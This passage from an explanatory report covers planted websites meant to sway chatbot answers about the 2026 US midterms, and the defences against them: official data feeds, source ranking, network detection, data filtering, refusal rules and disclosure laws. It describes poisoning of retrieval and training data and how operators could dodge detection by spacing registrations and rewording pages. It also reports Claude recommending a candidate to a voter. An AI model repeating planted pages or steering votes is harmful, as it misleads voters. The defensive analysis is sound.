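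Conversations did little better than advertisements. Before the election, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described how some campaigns used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Tadepalli noted that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept texting for an hour or more. The low reply rate supports Simon's point about attention, since voters hadn't asked for the messages.

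The argument from the polls is weaker. A party can lose despite effective advertisements, because voters respond to prices, the president and much else, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without them. The same reasoning would also imply that the fake local news sites were very effective, since Huo found that they mostly boosted Democrats, and the Democrats did better than their polls. But the polls could have missed by four points for many other reasons, such as who answered the pollsters' calls.

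A better test would compare the candidates the sites supported with similar candidates they ignored. Even that test would probably miss an effect as small as the one estimated above. A change of 100 votes in 300,000 is about 0.03 percentage points, and the polls were off by more than a hundred times that.

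## What can companies, election authorities and lawmakers do about it?

In 2026, AI companies focused mainly on improving answers about how to vote, and said almost nothing about pages written to make a chatbot favour a candidate. Companies can get the correct registration deadline from an election office, but there is no official source for whether Alder or Birch, the two invented candidates, would be better on housing. A voter who asks that still depends on whatever the chatbot finds.

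### What the companies promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all turned to Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects voting information from state and local election officials. OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to give this information directly in its answers, with links to official sources (*Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). In April, Anthropic promised a banner pointing American voters to TurboVote, the nonprofit's service (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Claude was due to include the data in its answers later, according to Democracy Works' *Preventing Mis- and Disinformation*. Google announced in September that official data would appear in its AI search products and in the Gemini app (Richardson, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, 2026).

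Microsoft and Perplexity promised less. In June, Bernard (2026) found no updated Microsoft policy, as reported in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. As of May, Microsoft's latest blog post on democracy was from November 2024. Perplexity ran an election hub in 2024 that answered only from selected sources such as the Associated Press, according to TechRadar's *AI meets democracy on Perplexity AI's new Election Information Hub*. The hub drew nearly four million page views in two days, according to Democracy Works, but by May 2026 Civic Tech Field Guide's *Perplexity Election Hub* listed it as inactive.

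| Company | What it offered American voters in 2026 | Stated measures against planted election sites |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Democracy Works data in answers, official links, live vote counts | None |
| Anthropic | TurboVote banner, later Democracy Works data in answers | None |
| Google | Official data in AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini, live results | None specific to elections, but its general spam and ranking systems apply |
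| Microsoft | No updated election policy by June | None |
| Perplexity | 2024 hub no longer active | None |

The policies that companies have published mostly treat the user as the possible attacker. Anthropic, for example, tested Claude with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and its latest models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. This test wouldn't detect when a user asks an honest question and gets an answer based on Peach State Bulletin, because the user's request isn't harmful. Companies may have other defences that they keep private, since publishing the details would help people evade them.

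Anthropic's models scored 95% and 96% on its bias test, which compares how Claude responds to prompts from across the political spectrum. A chatbot could treat every user evenly and still repeat a slanted page to all of them.

### Official data for voting questions

Democracy Works collects rules and dates from election offices, puts them in a standard format and supplies them through an interface that software can query. A chatbot can then look up a deadline instead of searching for a page that mentions it. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) points out that the United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, each publishing information in its own way. The nonprofit also argues that people seldom click on source links after reading an AI summary, which is a good reason to put the right date in the answer itself. In tests run before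 most of these changes, States United Democracy Center found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election site less than half the time.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a chatbot's answers to the same questions before and after its company adopted the data. Using the data should work well against both outdated PDFs and false deadlines planted online, because the chatbot no longer has to choose between web pages. It doesn't help with questions about candidates or with elections in other countries. Research cited in Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* found that chatbots answered 34% of questions incorrectly before Scotland's election in May 2026.

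Even a supplier of dates and addresses attracts political objections. Stoll's *AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, pointed out that Democracy Works had received money from Soros's Open Society and from Pierre Omidyar, a critic of Donald Trump. Funding alone doesn't make a polling address wrong, and anyone can check the address against the county's website. But the objection would be stronger if Democracy Works began to supply descriptions of candidates.

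Official sources can also fail. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots for an August 2026 brief, many of the broken links in their answers led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the brief, said AI companies should plan for formerly trusted agencies publishing false information, but he did not know what chatbots should do in that case. One possible safeguard is for chatbots to prefer the state or county office that runs the election over a federal agency that comments on it.

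Companies rely on web search to answer questions about candidates. Anthropic reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of more than 600 prompts about the midterms. Searching makes Claude less likely to recommend a candidate who has withdrawn, but it also means Claude could find a planted page when answering nearly any of these questions. How a chatbot chooses among results therefore matters more when it searches more often.

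### Ranking sources and recognising networks

A search system can rank pages partly by reputation, using a publisher's age, corrections policy, links from other sites or ratings by a firm such as NewsGuard. In the earlier example of eight pages, giving the network's five pages a fifth of the normal weight cut its share of the answer from 62.5% to 25%. Perplexity's 2024 hub went further and excluded everything outside its list.

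A system that judged sites by size and fame would hurt small publishers most. Few people outside Alaska have heard of the Juneau Independent, the local outlet that told readers who owned The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. Such a system might rank it no higher than the two sites it exposed. National newspapers would rank well, but they seldom cover county judgeships.

Propagandists can also exploit the good reputation of real news outlets. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, some of which published them (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A chatbot that treated those outlets as reliable would have accepted the stories. OpenAI caught the operatives because they used ChatGPT, and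 it would have had much less evidence if they had used a freely downloadable model.

Companies that demote partisan sites also risk being accused of bias. In July 2025 Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) reported, and the White House's AI adviser accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Demoting the sites in VisionHeight's research would mostly hurt Democrats and demoting Metric Media's would hurt Republicans, so either party could complain. A company that sells to the government has a financial reason to avoid that dispute.

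Recognising networks of sites requires less political judgement, because the search system doesn't have to decide whether a publisher is dishonest. Software can compare when sites were registered, which servers and code they use, how they link to one another and how much text they share. If these suggest that several sites have the same publisher, the search system can keep the most relevant page and drop the rest, or tell the model that the pages come from one source. A chatbot should likewise count an Associated Press story that appears in 200 newspapers as one report.

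Treating related sites as one would remove an important advantage of having many. As the Washington think tank CEPA points out, language models treat repetition and cross-references as signs of credibility. Operators could respond by registering sites months apart, rewording each page and removing the links, but that would take more work, and without links the sites would lose some of their apparent agreement. False matches are a harder problem, since independent newspapers often share a website template or a hosting company. A cautious system would therefore require several signs before treating sites as one.

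### Filtering training data

Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, has described its filtering in unusual detail. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages, including Russian. They first removed blacklisted domains, including sites that spread Russian propaganda. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, presumably because other sites had copied the propaganda or expressed the same views.

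They then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words that tended to appear together, and removed every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This cut about 5% of the Russian documents. The method doesn't distinguish propaganda from journalism, so it would discard a Russian exile's report on the war along with the Kremlin's version. A company could accept that loss in a model meant mainly to write good Latvian or Estonian. But it would be a bad way to prepare a chatbot for an election, because a model trained on nothing about a war is less able to recognise a false story about it.

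The five benchmarks Bergmanis and colleagues used test grammar, reading comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, so they also do not show whether the filter worked against propaganda.

Removing repeated text, an ordinary step in the same process, might do more against the "stronger choice" sites. For most languages, Tilde's software removed paragraphs when more than half of their five-word sequences had already appeared elsewhere. The sentence "Alder is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing" has 11 words and so seven five-word sequences. Changing "housing" to "taxes" alters only the last sequence and leaves six of the seven (86%) the same. If each sentence stood as its own paragraph, the software would remove the second one. It would still do so if "Alder" were also changed to "Birch", because five of the seven sequences would match.

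Tilde did not run this software on the English data because the collection was too large. It relied instead on the duplicate removal that the original collectors had done. An operator could also have a language model reword each sentence. Training filters don't affect retrieval, so even if a company cleaned its training data perfectly in August, its chatbot could still cite a new site in October.

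### Declining to answer

A company can train a model to decline certain questions, or add a separate program that checks the question or the draft answer and returns a standard message instead. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues call the second method "active moderation", to distinguish it from retraining the model. They tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the European and American elections of 2024, and found major inconsistencies between languages. A voter could therefore get a refusal in one language and an unchecked answer in another.

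Google was the most open about relying on refusals. In December 2023 it announced that it would restrict Gemini's answers about elections, and in 2024 it said it was extending the limits to AI Overviews and other products. By June 2026 it had partly reversed this policy. Bernard found that Gemini and Google Search's AI Mode answered questions about elections, while ordinary search still left out AI content.

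A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a planted page, but the voter may then take the question to a search engine. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, search results failed more often than the chatbots did. When Google replaced its summaries with lists of links in February, States United Democracy Center found that the lists came without guidance or a consistent recommendation to visit official state sites. Refusing to discuss some political subjects also counts against a model in OpenAI's and Anthropic's political bias tests, although Bernard doubts that a refusal is a sign of bias.

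A narrower rule would let a chatbot describe the candidates but not choose between them. Brazil has a similar binding rule, and an Israeli election official asked for one. Such a rule would block the most direct use of the "stronger choice" pages, though they could still influence how the chatbot describes Alder's housing policy. It is also hard to enforce when a user persists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Democratic voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude for strategic voting options in the mayoral primary. Claude gave her links to voter guides, then advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, to help stop the Republican. The voter had asked for tactics and stated her goal, so she might have found a refusal unhelpful. Many companies would struggle to write a rule that stops this answer but allows an explanation of how a top-two primary works.

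### What election offices can do

Election offices can make official information easier for chatbots to use. Many already do this through the Voting Information Project, which collects data on polling places, early voting sites and drop-off locations. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) describes how the data reach Google. An office that publishes its own pages can put deadlines in text instead of a scanned PDF, delete last year's version and check that its robots.txt file doesn't block the crawlers that chatbots use to fetch pages when answering questions.

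Election authorities could also help fill data voids about candidates. Some states already publish a pamphlet with a statement from each candidate. If a state asked every candidate for judge or legislator the same few questions and published the replies as ordinary web pages, chatbots would have at least one source that matched a voter's question and clearly identified who was speaking. The replies would be self-serving, but voters expect that from candidates. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited Kremlin-linked sites mainly where other information was scarce. If that also holds for local elections, publishing pages like these may help more than trying to find misleading ones.

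The other job is to monitor what chatbots tell voters. ISD's test is a workable model. It used 15 ordinary questions and five about disputed claims for each state, asked in English and Spanish. Testing six chatbots this way would produce 240 answers per state. Checking them would take 12 hours at three minutes each, so a state office could repeat the test every month, then every week as the election approached. Staff should save each answer with its date and links so they can later show what the chatbot said and which page it used.

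Election offices may lack the staff for this. Norden told Hendrix that federal agencies had withdrawn much of the training, free services and information sharing they once provided, and that many officials would no longer trust such help if it returned. In the Brennan Center's surveys, around 30% of election officials report threats, abuse or harassment, and security takes time they could spend on tasks like this. States could share the work by agreeing on common questions and one contact at each AI company. The companies might cooperate, since all those that had replied to the Brennan Center after it published its brief were willing to talk.

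### Disclosure laws and free speech

American campaign law has a gap that may cover these sites. Federal rules require a disclosure notice on political committees' public websites and on paid advertisements on other people's sites, but generally not on a private person's own site praising a candidate. If a political committee ran the sites in VisionHeight's research, it probably had to say so, but a single supporter may have been legally allowed to run them anonymously.

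Existing proposals would not cover much of this manipulation. The Brennan Center has called for clearer rules on online political advertisements and labels on misleading AI-generated images, but a self-published web page is not a paid advertisement. OpenAI supports a Senate bill against deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, but the bill would be hard to apply to a sentence like "Alder is the stronger choice", even if AI wrote it.

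Congress could require election websites to name their sponsor if the sponsor spends more than a set amount on them. The Supreme Court has tended to uphold such rules for election advertising, including by eight votes to one in *Citizens United* (2010). But the 1995 ruling on anonymous leaflets limits what a law can require of individuals, and a high spending threshold would miss a network that costs a few hundred dollars. A ban on posing as a newspaper would raise another problem, because the government would have to decide who counts as a journalist.

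The law on foreign agents already requires disclosure of foreign sponsors, but Clock Tower X's notices didn't reach chatbot users. Lawmakers could require the sponsor's name beside each claim, or a label that software can read, but neither would be enough unless chatbots also checked for it. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August, requires AI companies to put hidden labels in the images their tools make, yet most chatbots don't check for them (Ahmed, 2026, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*). Norden said that Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brennan Center's tests that used the labels, and that it became better at identifying AI images as a result. A law on sponsored websites would therefore have to give duties to AI companies as well as publishers, and the companies could object that the government was dictating their chatbots' answers.

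The European Union regulates the company more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections. A regulator can ask whether the company looked for these risks and took reasonable steps to reduce them, which could include testing for planted pages. It doesn't have to prove that a particular answer was illegal.

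It is less clear whether this law covers chatbots. It defines content moderation as action against material provided by a service's users, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own system. Stanusch and colleagues point out that Copilot falls under the law more easily because Microsoft built it into Bing, a designated search engine. Two companies could therefore have different legal duties even if their chatbots gave the same answer from the same page. The EU's AI Act covers language models, but the researchers note that it doesn't deal with content moderation or harms from false information.

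### Resilience in practice

The expert in Semafor's report wanted resilience, which means preparing for defences to fail sometimes. Correcting false claims quickly matters as much as blocking them. For example, suppose somebody plants 100 false claims, and each one that gets through reaches 50 voters a day. If a company blocks 90 but takes ten days to correct the other 10, 5,000 voters would see a false answer. If it blocks only 70 but corrects the other 30 within a day, 1,500 voters would see one.

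To correct an answer within a day, a company would need staff on duty before an election, a way for officials and candidates to report errors, and the ability to remove a page from its search index immediately. Deleting the page at its source isn't enough, because chatbots can keep citing it for days. The company would also need to test related questions, since a chatbot that stops repeating a false claim in response to one question may still repeat it when the question is reworded.

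Voluntary promises are a weak basis for this. Before the 2024 elections, AI companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content, but in 2026 Norden could no longer find the accord's website and knew of no recent reports on whether the companies were keeping their promises. If the law required companies to publish how quickly they corrected election errors, voters could at least compare chatbots.

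Norden also wants more humility from chatbots. After the California law took effect, Gemini reported which labels it had found in an image and told the user to consult other sources, instead of declaring the image real or fake. When a local race has little coverage, a chatbot could similarly tell the voter that it had found one candidate questionnaire and several sites with no named owner. That answer would be useful even if the chatbot had failed to detect that the sites were part of a network.

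Voters can help too, though they can't be expected to investigate every website. The Brennan Center advises them to check claims with election offices and independent fact-checkers, and to be wary of scandalous stories that appear just before a vote. This works well for checking an election deadline and fairly well for claims about a famous candidate, but it helps less with a little-known judge, because fact-checkers may not have written about them.

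False information also spreads by routes other than chatbots. Stockwell (2025) treats data poisoning as something that worsens other misuse of AI, including attempts to reduce turnout, in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, an analysis for the Alan Turing Institute that also proposes protections for the 2026 elections. An election office that discovers a false story about closed polling places should therefore correct it on its own website and on social media, and report it to AI companies. The correction may then reach people who don't use chatbots, as well as chatbots that search the web.
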